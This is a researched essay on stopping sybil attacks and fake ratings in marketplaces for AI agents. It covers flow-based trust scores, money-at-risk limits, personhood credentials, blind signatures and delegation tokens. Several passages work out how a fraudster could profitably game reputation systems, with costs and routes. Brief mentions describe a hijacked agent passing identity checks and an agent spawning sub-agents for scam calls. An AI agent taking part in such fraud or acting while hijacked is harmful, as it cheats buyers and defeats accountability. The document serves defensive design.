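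A platform should match ratings to its own sales records instead of relying on proof supplied by reviewers. On Base, the funding test flagged ratings with a proof of payment exactly as often as ratings without evidence. If the platform also wants to accept reviews from people who used a free service, it can show those reviews separately.

The platform should also recalculate scores without the groups of reviewers it suspects, as Xiong's team did. If most agents lose all their ratings, either the ratings are bad or the test that flags reviewers is too broad. To find out which, the platform can run the test on customers it knows to be independent and count how many are flagged.

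The most important recommendation is to limit influence per deployer instead of per address. One wallet on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A limit of one rating per wallet would stop that, but not someone with 1,181 wallets. In the earlier example of an agent with ten independent ratings averaging 80, suppose one party adds ten fake ratings of 100. The average rises to 90 if each fake rating counts in full, but only to 81.8 if all ten together count as one. Xiong and colleagues would also extend the ban on self-rating to every wallet that shares the owner's source of funds, so the ten ratings would not count at all if they came from the agent's own deployer.

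The limit depends on how well the platform knows who controls which accounts. A verified identity is strong evidence, but inferring common control from shared funding is a guess, and a wrong guess could count fifty honest strangers as one reviewer. When shared funding is the only evidence, it makes more sense to reduce the weight of the group's ratings than to delete them, and to let reviewers regain full weight by showing that they are separate people.

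## Treating unlinked agents as one party

A platform often has no evidence of which accounts share a deployer. A thousand new freight-data agents might come from a thousand students or from one fraudster. The third design assumes that one party controls all unlinked agents and limits what they can gain together.

A crude version would have all unlinked agents share one allowance, such as $1,000 of customers' prepayments at a time. A fraudster could steal no more than $1,000. But if the fraudster ran 990 of the 1,000 agents, those agents would use up nearly all of the allowance, and the ten honest students would get almost nothing. The limit has to restrict the fraudster's agents more than the students', which requires evidence that a fraudster can't fake.

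### Why accounts cannot prove that they are separate

Douceur studied how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers are separate parties. He assumed conditions that favor the defender, in which every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. Without a trusted authority, the only direct test is to set the accounts a task that one party could not do alone. A platform could, for example, send each account a different puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a full minute to solve, and reject any account that answers late.

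Douceur proved that testing accounts with computing puzzles has severe limits. A deployer with 200 times the computing power of an ordinary laptop can answer for 200 accounts, and the platform can't make the puzzles harder without excluding people with ordinary laptops. The platform also has to test all accounts at the same time, because if it tests them as they sign up, one laptop can pass once a minute and collect 1,440 accounts a day.

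Letting accepted accounts vouch for new ones gives fraudsters another way to get accounts accepted. If three accounts are enough to vouch for a new one, a fraudster with three accepted accounts can admit any number of others. Even a fraudster with one laptop and no accomplices benefits if the honest accounts run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest accounts, the fraudster could present a different identity to each group of three and get 333 identities accepted.

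To rule all this out, everyone would need nearly equal resources, all accounts would have to test each other at the same time, and each account would need more others to vouch for it than there are bad parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for any large network. Cloud computing has made equal resources even less plausible, since anyone can rent the power of a thousand laptops for a minute.

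A commercial platform is in a better position because it can rely on an outside authority. Douceur notes that some authorities are easy to overlook, such as the body that oversees internet addresses. A text-message check also relies on outside authorities, in this case phone companies, but it adds only 26 cents to the price of an American account. Personhood credentials would add a stronger authority. Without any authority, a platform can't prevent sybils from existing, but it may still be able to limit what they gain.

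### Copying the best seller's customers

*Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) examines what sybils can gain under rules that turn a network of trust between accounts into a score for each one. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of who trusts whom and gives no account a special role. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is symmetric, and so is a plain count of good ratings. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric rule is sybilproof but that some asymmetric ones are, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) summarises.

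The proof works by copying every account in a market. Suppose a market has 1,000 accounts, and the top-rated seller is a port-data service with 40 satisfied customers. A fraudster opens a duplicate of each account and has the duplicates rate each other exactly as the originals did. The duplicate port-data service then has 40 satisfied customers with the same histories as the real ones. A symmetric rule has to give both services the same score, so the fraudster ties for first place.

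People at the platform might notice such an obvious copy, but a symmetric rule couldn't punish it without punishing the real service equally. The fraudster may not need to copy the whole market. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a stronger version of the theorem in which sybilproofness fails even if the fraudster can add only one account. The exception is a rule that gives every account the same score, which is useless to buyers.

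The theorem covers only symmetric rules, and a score for AI agents can still resist sybils if it starts from a particular trusted party. Suppose a buyer trusts a new agent only to the extent that the buyer's existing suppliers and their customers connect the two. The copied market then gets no trust, because nothing connects it to those suppliers. Copying a supplier doesn't create a connection, since the buyer has never paid the copy.

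Some asymmetric rules protect more than others. According to Loiseau's slides, maximum flow (explained in the freight example below) prevents sybils from raising their owner's score but not always from improving its rank. One reason is that an account can sometimes lower a rival's score by withdrawing trust it used to pass on. PathRank, which scores an account by the shortest chain of trust to it, protects both score and rank. An account can cut off only those accounts whose shortest chain runs through it, and they already rank below it.

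Other impossibility results also depend on their definitions. A 2011 theorem showed that certain reputation rules can't prevent highly profitable sybil attacks, but *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that the theorem doesn't hold under stricter definitions of what the attacker gains.

### Starting from friendships

Early defences against fake accounts treated links in a social network as evidence of trust. SybilGuard (2006) and SybilRank (2012) follow short random chains of these links. Both assume that a fraudster can create any number of fake accounts and connect them to each other, but can persuade only a few honest people to befriend them. If one in a thousand of honest users' links leads to a fake account, a chain of ten random steps from an honest user has about a 1% chance of reaching one. If one in ten does, the chance is about 65%.

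As Prost explains, these systems assume that honest users are well connected to each other and have few links to fakes. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* objects that the users of an application may have few real-world friends among its other users. The problem is worse for agents, which have no real-world friends. An agent can follow thousands of accounts in a few minutes, and if honest agents automatically follow back, links to fakes are no longer scarce.

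Honest users can also look like fakes. A group of Icelandic freight agents that deal mostly with each other would have few links to the rest of the market, like a fraudster's network. Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks at the edges of a network defeat such methods.

### Following payments outward from the buyer

Payments to honest businesses are harder to fake than friendships. Suppose a buyer who has paid a mapping service $10 wants to choose a freight-data agent. A shipping firm has paid the same mapping service $6 and the student's freight agent $4. Trust can flow from the buyer to the mapping service, then to the shipping firm, then to the student's agent, but each link can carry only as much trust as the amount paid. The smallest payment is $4, so the student's agent receives 4 units of trust.

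A fraudster now creates 1,000 fake buyers. Together they pay the mapping service $2 and report paying $1 million to the fraudster's own freight agent. The $1 million costs the fraudster little because the same money can be returned and spent again. But trust can reach the agent only through the links between the mapping service and the fake buyers, which can carry only $2 in total. The agent therefore receives at most 2 units of trust, and the limit would be the same with a million fake buyers.

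To overtake the student's agent, the fraudster would have to spend more than $4 at the mapping service, which keeps the money. Nobody has to work out which accounts are fake. A thousand honest customers who had spent only $2 between them there would face the same limit, so the rule in effect treats the group as one party with $2 to spend. An honest deployer with ten agents loses nothing, because each agent can receive trust from its own real customers.

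### Testing flow on 66 million payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on real payments between agents. The study, from the research arm of Circle, a digital-dollar company, collected 66 million x402 payments made on 16 blockchains between March and August 2026. In these payments, 162,882 buyers paid 50,390 providers a total of $6.1 million, with a median payment of one cent.

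In the threat model, a fraudster can open any number of accounts and move money between them for only the network fee, assumed to be 1.7 cents. The fraudster can't forge payments from the honest buyer and doesn't control any provider that the buyer has already paid. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has paid the fraudster's seller. Under these assumptions, a fraudster who spends m dollars at providers the buyer has already paid can give the seller a score of at most m, however many fake buyers share the spending.

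Ramji and colleagues tried three ways to calculate the score. The strict version is ordinary maximum flow, so a seller can never score more than the buyer has spent at all known providers combined. This often leaves several sellers tied at the maximum. A summed version lets each of a seller's customers use the buyer's trust separately, with the score

Σ_c min(Σ_p min(w(b, p), w(c, p)), w(c, s)).

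Here w(x, y) is the amount x has paid y, b is the buyer, s is the seller, p runs over the buyer's known providers, and c runs over the other customers of those providers. In one of the paper's examples, the buyer has paid a known provider $4. Two other customers have each paid both that provider and the seller. The first paid $8 to each, and the second paid $1 to each. The strict score is 4 and the summed score is 4 + 1 = 5. In the amplified version, one customer can use capacity that another leaves unused, and the score is 8.

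For the test, the researchers calculated scores from 90 days of payments and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. Only 813 of the 136,646 buyers could be tested this way, because most never bought again and few of the others tried an established provider that was new to them. These 813 buyers had an average of 381 candidates each. The table shows how often each rule ranked the buyer's actual choice first, and the cost of getting a fake seller to the top, or into the top 25, of all 813 buyers' lists.

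| Rule | Actual choice ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage ranking | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Strict flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

In its main figures, the paper compares amplified flow with one rule on accuracy and another on attack cost. Its best accuracy is 23.6%, more than six times the usage ranking's 3.7%. Attacking it costs 20% of the buyers' total spending, compared with 0.9% for counting shared customers. But counting shared customers predicts almost as well as the best version of Anduin. Anduin's main advantage over it is that faking first place costs 23 times as much. Faking a place in the top 25 costs about 11 times as much.

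The 23.6% also comes from a different version than the 20%, one that uses the logarithm of each customer's spending so that one large payment doesn't dominate the score. But the logarithm also rewards splitting payments between fake customers. An honest customer who spends $100 can add at most 4.6 to a score, while 100 fake customers who spend $1 each can add up to 69. The version in the table, which uses dollars plus fees, is slightly less accurate but doesn't reward splitting in this way.

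An attack cost of 20% of buyers' spending deters a fraudster only if the attack would earn less than that. The 813 buyers had spent $41,331 in 90 days, so attacking all of them would be profitable if first place brought in more than $8,259. A fraudster could also target only the largest buyer, who had spent $12,612. Reaching the top of that buyer's list costs $291, or 2.3% of the buyer's spending, so a single theft of $300 would cover it.

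The cost may be even lower, because the fraudster's payments buy real services. A fraudster who needs mapping data anyway, or can resell it, recovers some of the cost. The same payments also build trust with every customer of the mapping service. Two dollars spent there can produce 2 units of trust with one buyer or with each of 500, so the rule limits the fraudster's score with each buyer but not the total amount stolen.

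### Limiting the money at risk

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) sets a limit on the money itself. In its design, a payment uses up trust while it is in progress. The design builds on Bazaar, a 2011 proposal for online marketplaces, and the paper notes that earlier systems used similar limits for unwanted messages and votes.

AgentValve starts from a set of trusted accounts called TrustRoots, which extend a fixed amount of trust to others. When a buyer wants to pay a seller, a program on the blockchain checks that chains of trust from the buyer to the seller can carry the full amount. If they can, the seller gets the money and the program reserves that much trust on every link. The buyer later reports on the result:

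- A good report releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link from the buyer to the seller, worth the amount of the payment.
- A neutral report, or no report before the deadline, releases the trust without adding any.
- A bad report permanently removes the reserved trust.

Suppose honest accounts have extended $20 of trust to a group of fraudulent sellers. The group can have at most $20 of honest buyers' money at risk at any one time, whether it has four accounts or 10,000. If it cheats a buyer out of $15 and the buyer reports it, only $5 of trust remains. The buyer doesn't get the $15 back, since the payment has already gone through, but the next victims can lose at most $5 in total.

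The limit doesn't cap total losses over time. If a buyer doesn't notice junk data before the deadline, the $15 of trust becomes available again and the group can steal another $15. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest different deadlines for different services, although longer deadlines tie up honest sellers' trust for longer. Honest trade also raises the limit, so a better record increases what an agent could steal, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues. After ten satisfactory purchases at $15 each, a buyer has extended $150 of trust to the freight agent, which could then take $150 for one large order and deliver nothing.

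New sellers can also pay dues by buying trust from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. The student could pay $15 and then accept one $15 order at a time. A fraudster who paid $15 and stole $15 would gain nothing, but would profit if the first theft went unreported and the trust could be used again.

Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest accounts by paying honest sellers and later leaving false bad reports. If chains can have up to ten links, each dollar paid to honest sellers can destroy at most $9 of trust. On a network built from real Ethereum transactions, the average loss was much lower and never exceeded 3.6 times the payments. Malicious buyers can tie up trust too, by making payments and not reporting on them until the deadline passes.

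Zhang and colleagues tested the main limit by adding up to 10,000 fake accounts to the network. The money at risk stayed the same, whereas under two simpler rules, based on total good ratings or total reported sales, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes. This result confirms that the software matches the proof, but it isn't independent evidence, because the fakes were added behind a limit they couldn't change.

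The tests of ordinary payments are more informative. In the Ethereum network, which had 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, the researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 between accounts that chains of trust already connected. No combination of routes could carry 44 of the payments, and AgentValve accepted only 50 of the 100, even with generous limits on the length and number of chains. In simulated networks with six links per account, it accepted at least 98% of payments when it could combine two or more chains of up to ten links.

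The collective limit therefore works much better in a mature market than in a new one, where people know least about each other. AgentValve's fees are also a problem for small sales. Approving a payment over a single direct link costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, while the median payment in the Anduin data was one cent. A private platform could do the same calculation on its own computers for far less.

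### What the limit costs honest agents

The student's first agent has no customers, so no payments lead to it and it has no score. Ramji and colleagues acknowledge that a new provider stays unrated until a customer of one of the buyer's known providers pays it. A new buyer has no past payments from which trust could start. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers begin with a set of approved sellers, but then someone has to approve the sellers. Even among the 813 buyers in the test, about 9% chose a provider that didn't appear on their list.

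This is harsher than ordinary dues because a newcomer can't always win a first sale by accepting a lower price. If every buyer picks from the top of the list, the student's agent never makes the sale that would put it there. The consultant's agent could get its first sale from an existing client, so the rule favours well-connected deployers even though it doesn't pass on their ratings.

A platform could soften this by reserving a few places in each list for unrated agents and keeping their orders small. If a fraudster ran 900 of the 1,000 unrated agents, random selection would give them about 90% of those places. With four places a day, each producing one order of at most $5, the expected loss would be about $18 a day. The platform could accept that loss to let honest newcomers in, and reduce it by giving one chance to each personhood credential instead of each account.

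Anduin also uses popularity as a proxy for quality. It predicts whom a buyer will pay next, not who will deliver good work. A payment for junk counts as much as a payment for accurate data, so a seller who cheated 1,000 honest buyers once each would appear to have 1,000 customers. In the test data, 51% of buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them. Some of those buyers may have needed only one purchase, but others may have been disappointed.

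Repeat purchases are probably better evidence. When Ramji and colleagues counted the days on which a customer had paid a provider, amplified flow ranked the buyer's actual choice first 25.5% of the time, its best result. To fake a long relationship, a fraudster has to wait as well as pay, although many fake accounts can wait at the same time. A private platform could also leave out refunded purchases, which Anduin can't identify from payments alone.

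Stronger defences can make scores less accurate for honest accounts. Prost simulated a different system that ranks accounts by the weakest of several signals, such as citations and reviews. Networks of fake accounts lost rank once their attacks grew beyond a small scale, but honest accounts' ranks matched the quality of their work less closely.

All these rules depend on which party trust starts from. Suppose the fraudster buys the mapping service that the buyer once paid $10. Fake buyers can now pay the service any amount, because the money goes back to the fraudster. In the summed and amplified versions of Anduin, 1,000 fakes could create 10,000 units of trust for about $34 in network fees. Strict flow would still allow only 10 units, because the buyer never paid the service more than $10. The versions that predict best therefore give much less protection than strict flow once a trusted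 supplier becomes fraudulent.

A fraudster can get into this position without buying an existing supplier, by delivering one honest $10 order. That makes the fraudster a known provider, which breaks the assumption behind Anduin's main guarantee. A platform could reduce the danger by calculating strict flow alongside the more accurate score and holding back any agent whose high score depends on a single supplier.

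If an ordinary account turns bad, AgentValve limits the damage to the amount of trust other accounts have extended to it. It has no such protection against a dishonest TrustRoot, because the proof assumes that all TrustRoots are honest. Using several TrustRoots with small budgets would reduce the harm any one of them could do. The platform would still have to decide who deserves to be a TrustRoot, which requires knowing something about the people behind the accounts.

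## Linking an agent to a person without naming the person

To use inherited or linked records, a platform has to know which agents share a deployer. It could ask every deployer for a passport, but most rules about records don't require a name. They only require the platform to recognise that two agents have the same deployer, or that a new agent belongs to someone it has banned.

A site can link agents to the person who deploys them by using a code instead of a name. Suppose a marketplace knows the freight-data deployer only as K7, and all three of the deployer's agents carry that code. The marketplace can count their votes as one, limit the total money they hold, and hold one agent's theft against the other two. If the deployer uses the code Q2 on a medical forum, neither site can tell from the codes that K7 and Q2 are the same person. The scheme fails if the deployer can easily get a second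 code for the marketplace.

### A name that is free but cannot be replaced

Friedman and Resnick showed that when people can freely change their names, newcomers must accept worse treatment until they build a reputation. They also described a way to use standard encryption to issue identifiers that people cannot change. These identifiers would make the worse treatment unnecessary and recover the gains lost to it.

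Such identifiers use blind signatures, which let an agency sign a pseudonym without seeing it. In a message quoted in *Re: Pseudonyms and Reputations* (1994), the cryptographer Hal Finney explained how a forum could use them. An agency that can recognise people gives each person one signature per forum, using a different type of signature for each forum. Each forum accepts only pseudonyms signed with its own type.

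In the best-known version, the agency publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. The result of every calculation is reduced to its remainder after division by n.

1. The person chooses a pseudonym m and a random number r, and sends the agency m × rᵉ.
2. The agency raises this to the power d and sends back the result, which equals mᵈ × r.
3. The person divides by r, which leaves mᵈ, the agency's signature on m.

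Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones show how the method works. Let n be 33, e be 3 and d be 7. Someone with the pseudonym 5 and the random number 2 sends the agency 7, because 5 × 2³ is 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The agency returns 28, the remainder of 7⁷, and the person divides it by 2 to get the signature, 14. Anyone can check the signature, because 14³ leaves a remainder of 5, the pseudonym. The agency has seen 7 and 28, but not the pseudonym or the final signature.

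If an agent belonging to K7 steals from a customer, the marketplace bans K7. The deployer can't get another pseudonym there, because the agency knows it has already given this person a signature for the marketplace. The agency doesn't know which pseudonym it signed, so it can't tell the marketplace who K7 is.

A permanent identifier also makes mistakes more damaging. An honest deployer whose agent misread a table can't start again with a new identifier either, so a platform that uses permanent identifiers would be wise to give old offences less weight over time.

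### Checking that each person enrols only once

Finney assumed that the agency could tell when it had seen the same person twice. *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* (Ford and Strauss, 2008) proposed "pseudonym parties" as a way to do this. People attend a gathering in person, and a sign-on service then gives each of them one persona on each participating site, without revealing which personas belong to the same person.

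Each person has only one body, so nobody can attend two parties if they all take place at the same hour, and an AI agent can't attend any. Parties held this way therefore meet two conditions, equal resources and simultaneous tests, that Douceur thought unrealistic on a large network.

Ford and Strauss thought volunteers could run the parties for very little money. But people who are ill, at work or far away that day would get no identifier. Ford (2020) argues in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* that three alternatives, online ID checks, biometrics and networks of mutual trust, all leave people vulnerable to exclusion, coercion, and the loss or theft of their identity.

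Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, would let many kinds of institution do the checking. A tax office, for example, could confirm that someone is a real person who has no credential from it yet, and then put one on their phone. When the person joins a marketplace, the phone uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the credential is valid and reveals nothing else about it. The marketplace receives a code that stays the same whenever this person returns. One common way to make such a code is to compute

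code = H(secret ‖ platform),

where H is a hash function and the secret never leaves the phone. The same person always gets the same code on one platform and an unrelated code on another. Even if the tax office and the platforms pooled their data, the credential would not let them connect the codes. If the deployer misbehaves, the platform suspends the code. The credential also expires or requires a fresh check from time to time, which limits what a thief or buyer can do with it.

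Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, but a person may hold credentials from several issuers. If the marketplace accepts five issuers, a deployer could have five codes. At a gain of $440 per theft, as in the earlier freight example, the deployer could make $2,200 before running out of codes. Adler and colleagues accept a small number of credentials per person because a single issuer would have too much power. Stubblebine and Syverson's *Authentic Attributes with Fine-Grained Anonymity Protection* enforces one registration per user but limits that power by dividing the work among separate registrars, issuers and validators.

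### From the person to the agent

A personhood credential doesn't show which agents act for its holder, so the platform also needs a delegated credential of the kind described earlier. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends the system behind "sign in with Google" buttons to provide one. The deployer signs in with a login provider, which issues a token describing the deployer. The deployer then registers the agent, which gets its own token, and signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and when its permission ends. The platform checks all three tokens.

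*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) reduces a similar check to four conditions. The agent must belong to this owner, the owner must have delegated this action, the current time must fall within the permitted period, and the owner must not have withdrawn permission. A program checks all four before it carries out the action.

These checks don't stop a banned deployer from returning. South and colleagues allow the deployer's identity to be based on an ordinary email account, and anyone can open another. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* distinguishes impersonation from mass registration. Digital signatures prevent a stranger from posing as a registered agent, but only the cost of registration discourages one owner from registering a thousand agents. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with personhood credentials, which would make the deployer's identity much harder to replace.

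Agents can also have identifiers of their own. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the company running an AI system give each instance an ID. The ID can include the instance's past incidents and links to any agents that created it. If an agent floods websites with spam, each site can block it only locally, but the sites can report its ID to the company, which can shut the agent down everywhere.

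Links between agents matter when one agent creates others. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent starts several sub-agents through different AI companies and has them make scam calls. Each sub-agent's ID points back to the original agent, so investigators can find the user. But the user could avoid creating this link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

If every chat session gets a new agent ID, the ID is as disposable as any other account. Chan and colleagues think it may be appropriate to include the user's identity in the ID only when the stakes are high. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. For them, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automatic service similar to Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites.

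| Method | Who issues it | What the platform sees | How it ends | Can a banned deployer return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind-signed pseudonym | An agency that can recognise people | One pseudonym per person | The platform bans it | Not without fooling the agency or borrowing a pseudonym |
| Pseudonym party | The organisers, through a sign-on service | One persona per person | The platform bans it | Not without someone else's persona |
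| Personhood credential | A government or other trusted body | A code that works only on that platform | Suspension by the platform, or expiry | Once for each further issuer |
| Agent ID | The company running the AI system | The agent and its history, but usually not the user | The company shuts the agent down | Yes, with a new agent |
| Delegation token | The deployer, with a login provider's support | The deployer's account and the agent's permissions | The deployer cancels it, or it expires | Yes, if a new login is easy to get |

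*AI Identity* (2026) warns that hundreds of copies of an agent can present the same credential and inflate the participant count in a vote or rating system. If the platform counts deployers' codes instead of agents, the extra copies don't raise the count.

### What companies and standards bodies have built

Most of the systems built since these proposals show that an agent has permission to act. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes several for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a customer's permission as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe have a standard for checkout by agents, and Visa has one that identifies agents to merchants. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay launched in Australia in January 2026. It lets the shop, its bank and the customer's bank see that an agent made the purchase.

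A payment card gives some evidence of who the deployer is, since a bank has usually checked the cardholder's identity. But one person can have several cards, and Adler and colleagues note that virtual cards can defeat checks that rely on payment cards.

Standards for delegation outside payments are less settled. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* minutes (2026) record a demonstration of MCP-I, a specification for agent identity and delegation from the company Vouched. Vouched has donated it to industry bodies. The W3C group had begun enforcing a ban on AI agents on its mailing list so that it could attribute every message to a person.

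The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing how to trace what agents do. In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session called *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, on agents that act for users across several services and organisations. The request's history shows that the IETF declined it on 6 July. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that a session with the same name took place at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco.

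IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft from May, would make it possible to reconstruct every step from the user's intent to the final action, including changes in who had delegated what. IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from August, covers agents that pass work to other organisations. Each handover should only be able to narrow the agent's authority. At present, often only the issuer's own policy enforces that limit, and the receiving organisation can't check it.

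Participants in another San Francisco session discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. A platform has to answer the same question before it can decide which ratings belong together. Flanagan adds that a site can check an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

Fewer systems try to show that each deployer is a different person. According to Adler and colleagues, the largest in 2024 was World, then called Worldcoin, which had announced 6 million sign-ups by July. That was less than 0.1% of the world's population. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October 2026 World launched tools for banks that combine biometric checks, cryptographic credentials and verification of AI agents. *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet* (Jadhav, 2026) describes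 a smaller trial by the companies Proof and Superfluid Finance, which lets agents present reusable identity credentials when they propose transactions.

A platform can therefore adopt existing delegation tools more easily than it can find a widely held credential that limits each person to one code. *Toward Web 4.0* (May 2026) found that no current standard guaranteed that agents in a vote were distinct parties.

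### One root credential, and a visible link

The Gradient Institute's framework for multi-agent systems, by Reid and colleagues, combines the two kinds of link. Each person would have at most one root credential, and each agent would be linked to a person so that other agents and the surrounding infrastructure can detect when several agents share a principal. The framework builds on both links and uses statistical detection of suspicious groups as a backup.

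Limiting each person to one credential and linking each agent to a principal don't work well separately. If the freight-data deployer has one credential but the platform doesn't connect agents to it, the deployer's ten agents still look like ten parties. They can also look like ten parties if every agent is linked to a principal but the deployer can register as a principal ten times.

*Toward Web 4.0* argues that proof of personhood doesn't transfer to agents, because they have no bodies and anyone can copy them for almost nothing. It suggests looking for a kind of uniqueness suited to agents, perhaps based on the model, the operator or a stake. The Gradient framework largely avoids this problem by counting the people behind agents, but it offers little help with agents that have no accountable person.

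If every agent on the marketplace can see the code K7, a competitor can track everything K7's agents do there. The marketplace could instead keep the codes private and publish only the result, for example that ten reviews came from three people. That would give deployers more privacy, but unlike with the public ratings under ERC-8004, outsiders could not check the marketplace's count.

Reid and colleagues acknowledge that these controls cover only agents whose deployers adopt them. A commercial service can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's, and nobody can force self-hosted agents to carry one.

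### Borrowed, lost and refused credentials

A deployer who can't get a second credential may be able to rent one. Someone who never intends to use the marketplace loses nothing by being banned from it, and might lend their credential for a few dollars. Bot operators already pay people a fraction of a cent for each CAPTCHA they solve.

The rental price determines how much protection the credential gives. In the earlier example of fake ratings, a deployer spent $10.10, including $2.60 for ten accounts, to gain $50 a month. If each fake customer needs a credential that rents for $20, the total cost rises to $207.50, which takes the deployer more than four months to recover. At $1 per credential, recovering the cost takes about 11 days. Even the $20 price would not deter a deployer who could steal $440 with one account.

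Lysyanskaya et al. describe a system that discourages people from lending their pseudonyms. All of a person's pseudonyms depend on one master key, and anyone who can use a pseudonym must in effect have that key. Lending a marketplace pseudonym would therefore give the borrower all the others, perhaps including one for a bank. The lender can get around this by keeping the key and logging in on the borrower's behalf. Adler et al. expect "authentication farms" to do this if one credential can open many accounts. If each credential can open only one account, a farm has to recruit a new person for each account.

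If someone loses the phone that holds their credential, the issuer should replace the credential. But if the replacement contains a new secret, the formula above gives a new code, and the marketplace would treat the deployer as a newcomer. An honest deployer would lose years of good ratings, and a banned one could start again by reporting a lost phone. The issuer therefore needs a way to carry the old code over to the new credential, which may require it to keep more information about the person. Someone who steals a credential can also leave its owner with a bad record, so the platform needs a way to remove any misconduct after the theft from that record.

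Issuers also make mistakes. Suppose an issuer compares each applicant's biometric data with that of 10 million people already enrolled. If one comparison in a million wrongly matches two people, an average applicant will match ten strangers. At one error in a billion, about 1% of honest applicants would still match someone else. A dishonest issuer is worse, because it can create a thousand credentials for people who don't exist, and each will pass all the platform's checks. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits. A platform could also stop accepting an issuer whose holders cause unusually many complaints, though honest holders would then lose their access too.

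Many people can't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Making credentials voluntary doesn't fully solve this because, as they point out, trustworthy deployers will want to show theirs, so people may come to distrust any agent without one. That inference is fair only if everyone can get a credential. Otherwise, a refugee who can't get one but runs a good freight-data agent would look the same as a deployer with something to hide.

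### When the deployer is a company

A limit of one credential per person doesn't suit companies. A firm with 100 employees could ask each of them to register an agent and praise the firm's products, and the platform would correctly count 100 people. If the firm instead registers all its agents under one employee's credential, that employee takes the blame for other people's decisions, and the firm loses its record when the employee leaves.

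Companies can have credentials of their own. *Proof, Enigma link KYB to authorized people, AI agents with biometrics* (Jadhav, 2026) reports on one that identifies a business and can extend its authorisation to AI agents. *Provable Authority* gives a more detailed design in which a company keeps one record of what its employees and agents may do. Before an agent acts, the system checks this record and reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the limit on total spending. If two agents each try to spend the last $100 at the same moment, only one succeeds. A platform could use the same method to enforce the shared allowance discussed earlier for a deployer with 500 agents.

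A company credential shows that a business exists, but its owners may be able to register another company. To stop a banned owner from returning through a new company, the platform could also ask for the owners' personal codes. It could use these codes only to check for bans and shared ownership, and keep the company's ratings under the company's own code.

### What the link reveals about a person

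Replacing a person's name with a code can still reveal private details, because the code links everything their agents do. Suppose one person's agents on a large shopping site buy groceries, compare wheelchairs and look for baby clothes. Under separate accounts, these activities would reveal little. If the agents all use the code K7, the site can infer that the household probably includes a disabled person and a new baby, and one delivery address may be enough to identify the household.

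Flanagan thinks agents could reveal more about people than ordinary browsing does, because people include their reasons when they instruct an agent. Her example is someone who asks for a cheap flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are keeping secret from their employer. A list of the airline websites they had visited would show much less. David Chaum's *Security Without Identification* similarly warned, long before AI agents, that computers could infer people's lifestyles and associations from everyday purchases.

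Such a leak is harder to recover from when codes can't be replaced, because a person with an ordinary account could open another. If a competitor works out who K7 is, it learns everything K7's agents have publicly done and can follow them in future.

The login provider may learn even more than the platform. South and colleagues warn that a company such as Google could follow a person's agents across every service that uses its login. The provider can give each site a different identifier for the same person so that the sites can't compare records, but the provider can still track the agents itself. Credentials that the person stores and presents directly avoid that problem, although South and colleagues note that cancelling and renewing them at scale would take more work.

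Separate codes for separate sites also protect dishonest deployers. A thief banned from one marketplace can start again on the next, and with 20 marketplaces could steal $440 twenty times. Marketplaces could agree to compute one shared code, but that would also let them combine what they know about honest customers. A reasonable compromise is to share codes only among sites where the same fraud is likely, such as sites that sell data. A large platform could do the reverse and use different codes for its shop and its health forum, though someone banned from one could still use the other.

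Victims of serious fraud may need a name as well. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a personhood credential alone doesn't identify anyone a victim could sue. For large orders, a platform could require a stake or, as described earlier, have a third party hold the deployer's name for release in legal proceedings.

### Knowing who sent an agent does not reveal its purpose

One objection is that even a perfect link between an agent and a person wouldn't show whether the agent can be trusted. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, writes that the web's new identity systems for agents will show who is at the door, but "won't tell you whether to open" it. A verified person can still plan a fraud. *AI Identity* adds that a valid credential can't prove that an agent is doing what its principal wants, so a hijacked agent may still pass every check.

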